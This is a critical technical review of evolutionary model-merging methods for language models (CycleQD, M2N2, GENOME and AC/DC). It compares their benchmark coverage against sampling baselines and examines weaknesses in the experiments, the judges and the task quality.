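CycleQD is a version of MAP-Elites that keeps one archive per task. In the main experiment, the tasks were writing short Python programs, querying databases and carrying out commands in an operating system. Each archive uses the score on its own task as quality and the scores on the other two tasks as descriptors. Each descriptor has 15 intervals, so an archive has 225 cells.

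The search runs as follows:

1. Fine-tune one expert per task from the same base model, and place all the experts in every archive.
2. Select the next archive in the cycle and choose two parents from it.
3. Merge the parents and mutate the child.
4. Test the child on all three tasks and offer it to all three archives.
5. Return to step 2. After 1,200 generations, merge the best model from each archive into one final model.

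The final merge gives each model a share proportional to exp(f), where f is its score on its own task. If the scores are 0.8, 0.4 and 0.4, the shares are about 43%, 29% and 29%.

Higher values of these descriptors are better, which is not true of foot contacts or a robot's final position. A cell for low database and operating-system scores may hold a model that another model beats on all three tasks. To spend less time on such models, CycleQD more often selects parents that do well on every task. A model with the archive's best score on all three is about four times as likely to become a parent as one with the worst score on all three.

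The base model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Kuroki and colleagues split each task's problems in half, using one half for the search and the other for the final test. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved.

| Method | Coding | Database | Operating system | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 67.3 | 5.3 | 25.2 | 32.6 |
| Coding expert | 70.4 | 21.2 | 20.7 | 37.4 |
| Database expert | 65.8 | 42.4 | 28.5 | 45.6 |
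| Operating-system expert | 66.3 | 0.0 | 30.4 | 32.2 |
| Fine-tuning on all the data | 67.3 | 37.1 | 36.7 | 47.0 |
| Plain average of the experts | 72.9 | 24.7 | 42.6 | 46.7 |
| Shares found by CMA-ES | 69.3 | 41.2 | 30.2 | 46.9 |
| Shares found by NSGA-II | 75.9 | 42.4 | 36.4 | 51.6 |
| CycleQD | 76.4 | 38.2 | 42.6 | 52.4 |

CMA-ES and NSGA-II are evolutionary methods; the first adapts a Gaussian distribution, and the second is for multi-objective optimisation. CycleQD scored close to GPT-3.5 Turbo, which averaged about 54%. Newer models have long since overtaken both, so the comparison between methods is now more informative than the scores.

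CycleQD's lead over NSGA-II is small. On coding, it amounts to one of about 200 test problems. CycleQD did better than NSGA-II on the operating-system task and worse on databases. Its lead over fine-tuning is larger, but Kuroki and colleagues didn't adjust the mix of training data for that baseline, a step CycleQD is partly designed to avoid. CycleQD took about 410 GPU hours, not counting the training of the experts, compared with 200 for fine-tuning on all the data.

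They also added the components one at a time:

| Version | Average |
|---|---|
| Separate MAP-Elites run for each task, no mutation | 47.6 |
| Cycling between tasks, no mutation | 49.4 |
| Cycling, random noise on the weights | 48.5 |
| Cycling, singular-value mutation | 51.7 |
| The same, preferring parents that do well on every task | 52.4 |

Random noise did slightly worse than no mutation, while the singular-value mutation added 2.3 points. This is the most direct evidence that the kind of mutation matters, but the test sets are small, so some of these differences may be luck.

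Sakana AI's *Population-based Model Merging via Quality Diversity* presents a population of small specialists as a possible alternative to ever-larger single models. But all of CycleQD's published scores come from the final merged model, so they show that an archive can help produce one good model but don't measure how useful the archived models are as a team.

### M2N2: competing for questions

M2N2, which Abrantes, Lange and Tang (2025) introduced in *Competition and Attraction Improve Model Fusion*, preserves diversity without descriptors or cells. The models in its archive compete for questions, each worth one point split equally among the models that solve it. Suppose models A and B both solve questions 1 and 2, while C solves only question 3. A and B get half a point for each of their questions, so all three models have a fitness of 1. By accuracy alone, C would score half as much as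 the others. The rule resembles Brant and Stanley's limit on how many agents could qualify by solving the same maze.

M2N2 also merges models differently. It picks a random split point in the list of weights, then mixes the parents in one proportion before that point and in the reverse proportion after it, so a child can take most of its early layers from one parent and most of its late layers from the other. The first parent is likely to have high fitness. The second is likely to solve questions the first gets wrong, especially questions that few models solve. Abrantes and colleagues use the term "attraction" for this preference in choosing the second parent.

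Abrantes and colleagues merged a mathematics model with a model that shops on a simulated website, both based on Llama 2 7B. Each method had 1,000 evaluations, and the scores are averages over three runs. They did not use mutation in this experiment because they consider random mutation ineffective on large models, though they used it on a network with 19,210 weights.

| Model or method | Mathematics | Shopping | Average |
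|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics model | 74.2 | 0.0 | 37.1 |
| Shopping model | 6.3 | 88.9 | 47.6 |
| M2N2 | 40.2 | 86.8 | 63.5 |
| M2N2 without attraction | 40.3 | 85.8 | 63.0 |
| M2N2 without split points | 34.3 | 88.0 | 61.2 |
| MAP-Elites | 36.7 | 83.6 | 60.1 |
| Genetic algorithm | 32.2 | 87.9 | 60.1 |
| CMA-ES, one share per layer | 47.2 | 50.9 | 49.1 |

The split point improved results by about two points, but the effect of attraction was smaller than the variation between runs. Even the best merge lost almost half of the mathematics model's ability, so a merge can have a high average despite a large loss on one task.

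Abrantes and colleagues also tracked each archive's task coverage on the training questions, which M2N2 kept high. MAP-Elites, with a 4 × 4 grid of scores on the two tasks, had more varied models but lower task coverage, because it reserved cells for models that did badly.

### GENOME and later methods

GENOME is closer to an ordinary genetic algorithm. *Nature-Inspired Population-Based Evolution of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) evolves only LoRA weights, small matrices that fine-tuning adds to a model while leaving its original weights fixed. The method starts with ten experts fine-tuned from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and mixes them at random to form a population of ten. Crossover gives the fitter parent a larger share in the child, and mutation adds slight noise to some of the weights. Selection keeps the fittest models and fills the remaining places by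 a random draw that favours high fitness. No rule rewards a model for being different, so diversity comes only from the starting mixes, mutation and chance in selection.

GENOME+ adds one operation that moves each model towards the population's successful changes and away from unsuccessful ones, and another that combines the answers of the three best models. The search used 200 examples per task. The table compares both versions with the best starting expert and with Model Swarms, an earlier method that moves models through weight space towards the best ones found.

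| Task | Best expert | Model Swarms | GENOME | GENOME+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 40.8 | 45.8 | 49.3 | 51.2 |
| Reasoning about a text (DROP) | 30.4 | 34.5 | 35.3 | 47.1 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 52.9 | 55.9 | 56.7 | 56.4 |

On DROP, the GENOME+ score fell from 47.1 to 37.0 when only one model answered, so most of that gain came from combining three answers. Removing mutation lowered the score by 1.3 to 3.2 points on all three tasks in the ablation. Random noise can therefore help, at least when it is slight and limited to LoRA weights.

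Work in 2026 has tried to make the search for good merges more efficient. *EvoGM* (2026) replaces random variation with a generative model that learns which combinations work, and uses the best merged models as the experts for the next round. *Darwin Family* (2026) first evolves merging recipes using an estimate of their quality that takes little compute, then builds and tests only the most promising models. According to the survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), Bayesian optimisation finds merges about as good as those found by evolution with far fewer evaluations, particularly when the search only has to set the mixing shares.

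### Which models can merge

CycleQD's crossover requires parents fine-tuned from the same base model, because weights at the same position in two separately trained networks may have different functions. For example, suppose the first neuron in one network responds to dates and the second to names, and the reverse is true in the other network. Both networks work, but averaging their weights produces two neurons that each respond to a mixture of dates and names.

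Merging can work poorly even when the parents share a base model. Abrantes and colleagues note that merging becomes impractical when extensive fine-tuning has moved the parents far from their base, and that there is no standard measure of compatibility. Dai and colleagues had poor results merging a set of Llama 3 models, although CycleQD's experts also came from a Llama 3 model. How the parents were fine-tuned therefore seems to matter as well as their model family.

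Kuroki and colleagues merged pairs of image models that outline objects to see whether low similarity between two models predicts a poor merge. They measured similarity by comparing the singular values of the two task vectors. Experts on polyps and skin lesions had a similarity of 0.99, and their merged model kept 96% of the experts' performance on average. For polyps and leaves, the similarity was 0.93 and the merged model kept 62%. Over six pairs, the correlation between similarity and performance was 0.83. But the merged model from the least similar pair, at 0.88, kept 70%, so the measure isn't a reliable predictor. It also leaves out the singular vectors, so two task vectors could have a similarity of 1 and still change the model in very different ways.

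The results of merging also depend on the knowledge in the parent models. On the parts of one benchmark that test knowledge, such as law and history, GENOME scored 27.5%, slightly below the best expert's 27.9%. On the parts that test reasoning, it raised the score from 23.2% to 25.2%. One would expect this pattern if merging recombines abilities but doesn't supply missing facts.

### Specialists with the same score

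CycleQD's descriptors are total scores, and Dai and colleagues point out that these can hide specialists. Suppose a science test has ten physics and ten biology questions. One model solves all the physics questions and none of the biology questions, and another does the opposite. Both score 50% in science. If their other scores are also similar, they fall in the same cell and the archive keeps only one of them, although together they solve the whole test. Narrower cells wouldn't separate them, because their science scores are identical.

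Treating physics and biology as separate tasks would solve this, but each extra task adds a dimension to the grid. With 15 intervals per descriptor, three tasks need 225 cells per archive and ten tasks need about 38 billion. Skill vectors can distinguish the two models without extra tasks, because the models' vectors differ on all 20 questions.

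## Evolving language models and their tasks together: AC/DC

AC/DC, short for Assessment Coevolving with Diverse Capabilities, evolves a population of language models together with the tasks that test them. Dai and colleagues presented it at the ICLR conference in April 2026. AC/DC makes new models by merging existing ones, as CycleQD does, while a larger language model keeps writing new tasks, much as in OMNI-EPIC. The aim is a team of small models that together solve as many problems as possible, including problems from benchmarks not used in the search.

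### One generation

A run starts with four hand-written tasks and three models fine-tuned from the same base, usually one each for general instructions, mathematics and code. From then on, AC/DC keeps up to 16 active models and 250 active tasks. Each generation works like this:

1. Make eight children by merging random pairs of active models and adding noise to the 256 largest singular values of each weight matrix.
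2. Test each child on the active tasks, with at most 512 tokens per answer, and record its skill vector.
3. Discard children that write incoherent text.
4. Keep 16 of the old and new models, using a score that rewards solving tasks that better models fail.
5. In every fifth generation, save the active models in a permanent archive, write new tasks and retest the models on them.

AC/DC's merges vary more than CycleQD's. The random numbers that set each parent's share have a standard deviation of 0.5, compared with 0.03 in CycleQD, so a child can resemble one parent much more than the other.

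Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which Dai and colleagues call the scientist, writes the tasks. Each task is a short Python program containing a question and a function that marks an answer as right or wrong. The function can calculate the right answer, run code the model has written, or use the scientist to judge the answer. Topics range from the area of a circle segment to logical fallacies and a position paper on genetic engineering.

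To create a task, the system picks an existing one as the parent and checks what share of the models solve it. If the parent is too easy, the scientist writes a harder version, and if it is too hard, an easier one. Otherwise, the scientist writes a new kind of task. A judge model then compares the result with the three most similar tasks in the archive and rejects it if it isn't interestingly new. The scientist also tries to solve its own task and has up to three rounds to correct mistakes. Finally, if none of the models can solve the new task, the system replaces it with the parent.

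A run lasts 50 generations and takes about 324 GPU hours, including those used by the scientist. It produces roughly 80 archived models and 1,000 tasks, and rejects about as many tasks as it keeps. Dai and colleagues report 4 GPU hours per model, compared with 100 to 100,000 for training a 7-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning. But merging only recombines what earlier fine-tuning produced, and the 4-hour figure excludes the compute used to train the three original models.

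### A novelty score that counts only successes

AC/DC selects models with a modified form of dominated novelty search, which scores each agent by its distance from better agents. An ordinary distance between skill vectors would make a model that fails every task look highly novel, because its vector differs from a good model's in many places.

Dai and colleagues avoid this by counting only the tasks that a model solves and a better model fails. They also give each task a weight wᵢ, the share of the current models that fail it. For a model x and a better model y, the advantage of x is

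> u(x, y) = 100 · (total weight of the tasks that x solves and y fails) / (total weight of all tasks).

The novelty score of x is the average of the three lowest values of u(x, y), where y ranges over the models better than x. If fewer than three models are better, the average includes all of them. If none are better, the score is 999.

In an example with three models and five tasks, the task weights are 0, 1/3, 1/3, 2/3 and 2/3, which add up to 2.

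| Model | Tasks solved | Quality | Novelty score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.8 | 999 |
| B | 1, 2, 3 | 0.6 | 0 |
| C | 1, 5 | 0.4 | 33 |

B solves nothing that A can't, so it scores 0. C solves task 5, which both better models fail, and scores 100 · (2/3) / 2, or about 33. If the archive has two places, it keeps A and C, which together solve all five tasks.

A task that every model solves has weight 0, so it doesn't affect novelty. A task that no model solves has weight 1, but no model gets credit for it, so it lowers all the scores in the same proportion. Such tasks waste evaluations, but they don't change the models' ranking or which ones survive.

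### Pass marks followed by a contest

AC/DC has one minimal criterion for models and another for tasks. A model passes if its text is coherent, even if its answers are wrong. A judge model checks its answers to three random tasks for jumbled words, endless repetition, empty answers and similar faults. A task passes if at least one model solves it, the same criterion Brant and Stanley set for their mazes.

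Minimal criterion coevolution selects individuals only by whether they meet the criterion. In AC/DC, up to 24 models compete for 16 places after the coherence check, so a model can pass the check and still be eliminated immediately.

The contest pushes models to keep improving after they pass, which a pass mark alone doesn't do. But it also makes a change with no immediate benefit less likely to survive, because a child that solves nothing new scores 0, however coherent it is. A weaker model can survive only by solving something unusual. Some of these models become stepping stones. One member of a final Qwen2 team descends from a model that solved 47.6% of its tasks, fewer than either of its parents (52.8% and 48.8%).

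Removing the coherence check lowered task coverage in experiments by Dai and colleagues, so the contest alone apparently doesn't eliminate every broken model. They argue that a broken model can match an answer by accident. A partly broken model could also solve a few rare tasks, win a place for its novelty and pass its faults on to its children.

The AC/DC paper didn't test the method without its criterion for tasks. The criterion frees places for useful tasks, but it may also delete a task that a slightly better model could have solved. Unlike POET, AC/DC doesn't train its agents, so a task that is too hard becomes useful only if a later merge happens to produce a model that solves it.

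### Choosing the team

After the last generation, Dai and colleagues test every archived model on every archived task and pick the N models that together solve the most tasks. On average across four model families, teams of eight chosen this way covered 68.2% of the benchmark questions, compared with 67.4% for the eight models with the highest individual scores and 65.7% for eight random models from the archive. Choosing for coverage therefore helps a little more than choosing for individual scores, but most of the coverage comes from having eight decent models.

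Each of the eight models in the Qwen2 team solved between 53% and 62% of the archived tasks. One of the eight was the original general-purpose model, unchanged. On a benchmark of university subjects, one evolved model answered chemistry questions that the rest of its team got wrong, while others did best in biology or business.

### Coverage compared with repeated sampling

The main tests use eight benchmarks of general knowledge, science, reasoning, mathematics and code, four of them in versions without answer options. The tables give average task coverage in percent. "General model" means repeated samples from the original general-purpose model, and "three originals" means answers from all three starting models.

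| Teams of three | AC/DC | General model | Three originals | One answer from a large model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 7B | 62.02 | 62.46 | 59.96 | 61.32 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 69.11 | 68.71 | 64.71 | 65.26 |
| Qwen3 14B | 73.54 | 73.05 | 73.75 | 69.32 |
| DeepSeek V1 7B | 49.64 | 40.29 | 39.95 | 47.68 |
| Llama 3 8B | 53.16 | 55.77 | 54.41 | 58.22 |

| Teams of eight | AC/DC | General model | Three originals |
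|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 7B | 70.15 | 71.19 | 72.86 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 75.04 | 74.43 | 75.48 |
| Qwen3 14B | 78.80 | 77.26 | 79.57 |
| DeepSeek V1 7B | 60.37 | 53.33 | 53.63 |
| Llama 3 8B | 61.44 | 65.53 | not reported |

The large models come from the same families and have 67 to 235 billion parameters. GPT-4o scored 68.10 with one answer per question. Newer models have long since overtaken GPT-4o and the models in the tables, so these results are useful for judging the method but are weak evidence of what the best current systems can do.

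Dai and colleagues emphasise that eight evolved Qwen2.5 models cover 6.9 percentage points more than GPT-4o. But eight samples from the original Qwen2.5 model beat GPT-4o by 6.3 points, so nearly all of the lead comes from having eight attempts.

The AC/DC paper reports that its teams of eight beat repeated sampling of the general model by an average of 2.0 points across four model families. This average excludes Llama 3, which the paper discusses separately as an example of models that merge badly. Including Llama 3 reduces the lead to 0.8 points. The remaining lead comes from DeepSeek, as the other four families trail repeated sampling by an average of 0.7 points.

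The most important comparison is with the three original models, because anyone who can run AC/DC already has them. Dai and colleagues drew three answers from the general model, three from the code model and two from the mathematics model. This baseline, which uses no search, had higher coverage than the evolved team in all three Qwen families, by 2.7, 0.4 and 0.8 points.

### The replies to the stronger baseline

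Dai and colleagues give several reasons for not treating the eight answers from the three original models as a main baseline. They object that a person chose the 3-3-2 split by hand and that other splits would give different results. But they also call the choice arbitrary, and they report only one split. Sampling three models about equally often is an obvious baseline, and it requires none of AC/DC's 324 GPU hours.

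The paper adds that AC/DC consistently beats the baseline in the extreme case where all eight answers come from the general model. Its own tables show that this isn't true for Qwen2 or Llama 3.

The comparison gives both sides eight answers, so the effect of discovering new models is not mixed with the effect of having more answers.

Their best reply is that on the four benchmarks without answer options, the evolved team covered more than the three originals in every case for Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek. The Qwen3 loss also depends entirely on one set of short programming problems, where the three originals scored 95.4% with eight answers and 81.6% with three. No other method or model in the main coverage tests scored above 87% on those problems, so the 95.4% figure may be an error. Without that benchmark, AC/DC would lead on Qwen3 by about half a point.

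However, the open-ended tests favour AC/DC because they cut answers off after 256 tokens, and AC/DC selects models that can answer within 512. Dai and colleagues observe that the evolved models tend to be more concise, and present this as a benefit of choosing the right selection criteria. Conciseness is a benefit if the user wants short answers, but it isn't evidence of broader knowledge.

The choice of judge may also affect the benchmark scores. In Sakana AI's released *AC/DC* code, the default benchmark judge is Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which also writes the tasks and judges many of the answers during the search. Evolution may therefore have favoured models whose wording this model scores highly. The benchmark judge is given the correct answer, which limits the problem but doesn't rule it out.

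### Why DeepSeek is different

DeepSeek is the only family in which AC/DC clearly beats every sampling baseline, probably because of its starting models. Its code "expert" is a base model without instruction tuning. The baseline takes three of its eight answers from this model, which probably wastes some of them. The general model is weak at mathematics. On a set of competition problems, eight samples from it covered 34.9%, while the evolved team covered 64.0%.

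Merging can combine the specialists' knowledge with the general model's ability to follow instructions. This would explain why the evolved team also gained 14 points over the three originals on a reasoning benchmark and 12 on school mathematics. If so, AC/DC helps most when the original models have useful knowledge but can't use it reliably on their own, though results from one model family aren't enough to establish this.

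The gain also seems to come more from the team than from better individual models. On DeepSeek's own archive of synthetic tasks, the best original model solved 44.2% and the best merged model solved 41.8%. In the three Qwen families, the best merged model beat the best original. With Qwen2, for example, it solved 61.3% of the tasks, compared with 50.6% for the original. Dai and colleagues report a 79% improvement for Qwen2, but they compare the three best merged models with the average of all three originals, two of which are specialists. The merged models also had an advantage because evolution had selected them on many of the same tasks.

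### Turning coverage into one answer

Dai and colleagues also tested best-of-N selection, using the standard benchmarks with answer options. The table gives the average percentage of questions answered correctly.

| Family | AC/DC, best of eight | General model, best of eight | One answer from a large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 | 64.59 | 64.25 | 66.78 |
| Qwen2.5 | 69.22 | 70.05 | 70.33 |
| Qwen3 | 72.41 | 71.91 | 71.04 |
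| DeepSeek V1 | 58.81 | 50.89 | 53.87 |
| Llama 3 | 58.10 | 60.78 | 62.34 |

Again, only DeepSeek shows a large gain over repeated sampling. With three answers instead of eight, the three originals beat the evolved team in all three Qwen families. The four teams of eight in the main comparison scored between 1.0 and 14.6 points below GPT-4o.

On the short programming problems, the selection step lost many correct answers. At least one of the eight small, evolved Qwen2 models solved 74.4% of the problems, but the reward model that chose among their programs picked a working one for only 59.8%. The large Qwen2 model solved 70.4% with one answer per problem. The small models would have beaten it if a perfect verifier had chosen among their programs, but with the reward model they scored 10.6 percentage points lower.

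The large models' scores also call for caution. The large Qwen3 model got 8.5% on four-option graduate-level science questions, where random guessing would give 25%. Dai and colleagues explain that most of the baselines' answers to these questions ran past the token limit and often counted as wrong. If the large model had guessed on this benchmark, its average would have been about 73.1%, above AC/DC's 72.4%.

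The length limit also affects the coverage comparison, because scores under such a limit partly measure how briefly each model answers. On the open-ended version of the same science benchmark, which allowed 256 tokens, the large Qwen2.5 model scored 0% and the large Qwen3 model 0.3%. In a separate test with a shorter limit for mathematics and code, the large Qwen2.5 model fell from 82% to 28% on competition problems, while the evolved team fell from 88% to 54%.

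### Which parts of the method matter

Dai and colleagues ran reduced versions of AC/DC on Qwen2 and compared the full method with two earlier methods, plain dominated novelty search and CycleQD. The table gives average coverage over seven benchmarks, excluding the competition mathematics problems.

| Version | Team of three | Team of eight |
|---|---|---|
| Full AC/DC | 60.82 | 69.00 |
| Selection by quality alone | 58.36 | 67.82 |
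| No mutation | 59.66 | 67.81 |
| No novelty check for tasks | 60.32 | 68.63 |
| No coherence check for models | 58.43 | 68.12 |
| None of these four components | 58.46 | 61.98 |
| Dominated novelty search on benchmark problems | 60.18 | 66.48 |
| CycleQD on benchmark problems | 59.85 | 65.42 |

For teams of eight, removing any one component lowers the score by 0.4 to 1.2 points, but removing all four lowers it by 7.0, almost twice the sum of the separate losses. The components therefore seem to compensate for one another. If selection ignores novelty, for instance, mutation and varied tasks may still produce different models.

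The last two methods searched on 200 problems, 50 each from school mathematics, short programs, operating-system commands and database queries. Dai and colleagues stress that AC/DC won without training on benchmark problems, but only two of these four problem sets come from benchmarks in the final test. The 200 problems are also a narrow basis for choosing models that must answer questions about law or biology, whereas AC/DC had about 1,000 tasks on many subjects.

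Judging by the table, this difference in tasks appears to account for much of the lead. Even when AC/DC selected by quality alone, its team of eight covered 67.8%, which is higher than the coverage of dominated novelty search on the benchmark problems. Selecting for novelty added 1.2 points. A fairer test of the selection rules would give all three methods the same tasks.

These differences may also depend on chance. Dai and colleagues tested significance by resampling the differences between two methods across the benchmarks. This shows whether a lead is consistent across benchmarks, but not whether a second run would reproduce it. They report repeat runs only for Qwen2.5, where the scores for teams of eight from two AC/DC runs had a standard deviation of 1.8 points on the average benchmark. Averaging over benchmarks reduces this noise, but a loss of 0.4 points in a single run is still weak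 evidence.

### Do the tasks need to keep changing?

The argument for coevolution is that a fixed set of tasks stops producing new kinds of model. Dai and colleagues report that for Qwen2.5, letting the tasks evolve raised the coverage of eight models by 3.62 points, from 64.31% to 67.93%. With three models, the gain was 0.11 points.

However, they didn't run a separate search with fixed tasks. The lower figure comes from a team chosen at generation 5, just before AC/DC first changes its tasks, and the higher one from teams chosen after 50 generations, averaged over two runs. The later teams had newer tasks, but their models had also gone through ten times as many generations and came from a larger archive, so the comparison doesn't separate these effects.

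Dai and colleagues argue that a search with fixed tasks would have stalled near generation 5. As evidence, they show that dominated novelty search on the 200 benchmark problems soon admits few new models, while AC/DC keeps admitting them. This is suggestive, but the benchmark problems were fewer and narrower than AC/DC's initial tasks. Changing the tasks also partly causes the steady flow of new models, since each change alters the scores that decide which models stay. Running 50 generations on the first 250 tasks would test the claim directly.

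There is better evidence that the choice of tasks matters. The four starting tasks include a simple programming exercise. When Dai and colleagues left it out, the coverage of eight Qwen2.5 models rose from 67.9% to 69.3%, with gains on general knowledge and losses on code. Their main Qwen2.5 results match the run without the exercise. With all four starting tasks, the eight models would have done worse than eight samples from the general model on all four open-ended benchmarks, by 0.9 to 4.7 points. The search never used benchmark scores, but its outcome was sensitive to a small choice made before it began.

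The choice of scientist model also affects the results. A larger scientist, Qwen3-235B, produced only 555 tasks because its programs often exceeded the length limit, and coverage with eight Qwen2 models fell from 66.9% to 65.5%. Dai and colleagues had tuned the prompts and limits for the smaller scientist, so the result doesn't show that larger models write worse tasks.

Dai and colleagues also measured the variety of the task archive with the Vendi score. The score rose throughout the run, but more and more slowly. At generation 45, the system still added 71 tasks, of which 48 were new kinds of task and 23 were harder versions of old ones. Earlier, most new tasks were harder versions. They interpret the shift as a sign that the models had reached the limit of what they could solve.

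### Checking the tasks

Three expert reviewers assessed 45 synthetic tasks and 49 benchmark tasks without knowing which was which. They judged 97.8% of the synthetic tasks to be correct. They also judged 68.9% of the synthetic tasks to be unlike standard benchmark tasks and 37.8% to be creative, compared with 10.2% and 6.1% of the benchmark tasks. These results support the claim that the scientist writes clear and fairly unusual questions.

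"Correct" meant only that the instructions were clear, consistent and possible to follow. Dai and colleagues told the reviewers to ignore details of the implementation, so the reviewers didn't check whether the program marks answers correctly.

One task printed in the paper has a wrong answer key. The task is to write a function that finds the longest series of letters that appears in the same order in two lists. For A, B, C, D, E and the same letters in reverse, the key gives all five letters, but the right answer is a single letter, so a correct function fails this test.

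Errors can also favour the evolved models. Dai and colleagues print a merged model's proof that there is always a prime between n and 2n, as an example of a task that only a merged model solved. They call the answer correct, but the proof is invalid because it asserts, without justification, that a number constructed to have no small prime factors must have a factor below 2n. A judge that accepts such proofs rewards models for writing text that looks like a proof.

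The reviewers' agreement is also uncertain. Each of the 94 tasks was assessed only once, so the study can't show whether two people would judge the same task alike. Dai and colleagues infer strong agreement because the reviewers' average ratings didn't differ significantly, which is much weaker evidence. The reviewers did differ on creativity, calling between 21% and 69% of their synthetic tasks creative.

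### Choosing models that merge

Like the Llama 3 models, the official Qwen2.5 models for general use, code and mathematics merged badly, so the reported experiments replace the official code and mathematics models with two versions fine-tuned by other developers. Published averages over the successful families therefore overstate what someone should expect from an arbitrary set of models.

Dai and colleagues looked for a warning sign in the distances between the three models' weights. They divided the smallest of the three distances by the largest:

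| Starting models | Smallest distance / largest distance | Result of merging |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 | 0.047 | good |
| Qwen2.5, as used | 0.097 | good |
| DeepSeek V1 | 0.642 | best |
| Llama 3 | 0.786 | poor |
| Qwen2.5, official | 0.834 | poor |

A low ratio means that two of the models are much closer to each other than to the third. Dai and colleagues first expected only ratios below 0.1 to be favourable, but DeepSeek, their best case, is the exception. They warn against generalising from five sets.

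The coherence check provides a more practical warning. It rejected far more children in the Llama 3 run than in the Qwen2 run. Dai and colleagues found that a large number of incoherent models in the first few generations reliably predicted a poor final team, so a user can stop such a run early.

### Later work

No independent replication of AC/DC appears to have come out by early December 2026, although the code is public. Later work on evolutionary merging mostly uses fixed problem sets. *Model Merging to Evolution* (2026), for example, merges specialists based on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model but doesn't evolve the tasks. It tests the models on benchmarks of reasoning, mathematics, code and translation, including some tasks the search hadn't used.

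Other work combines models without merging their weights. *Trinity* uses evolution to train a small coordinator, which sends each step of a problem to one of several language models and assigns it to think, work or check. The models don't need a shared base, and their weights can be private. Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu* describes a commercial system that coordinates leading models in a similar way, and compares its results with those of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos Preview. Such a coordinator could also address the gap between coverage and final answers, because it can choose a model before any of them has answered.
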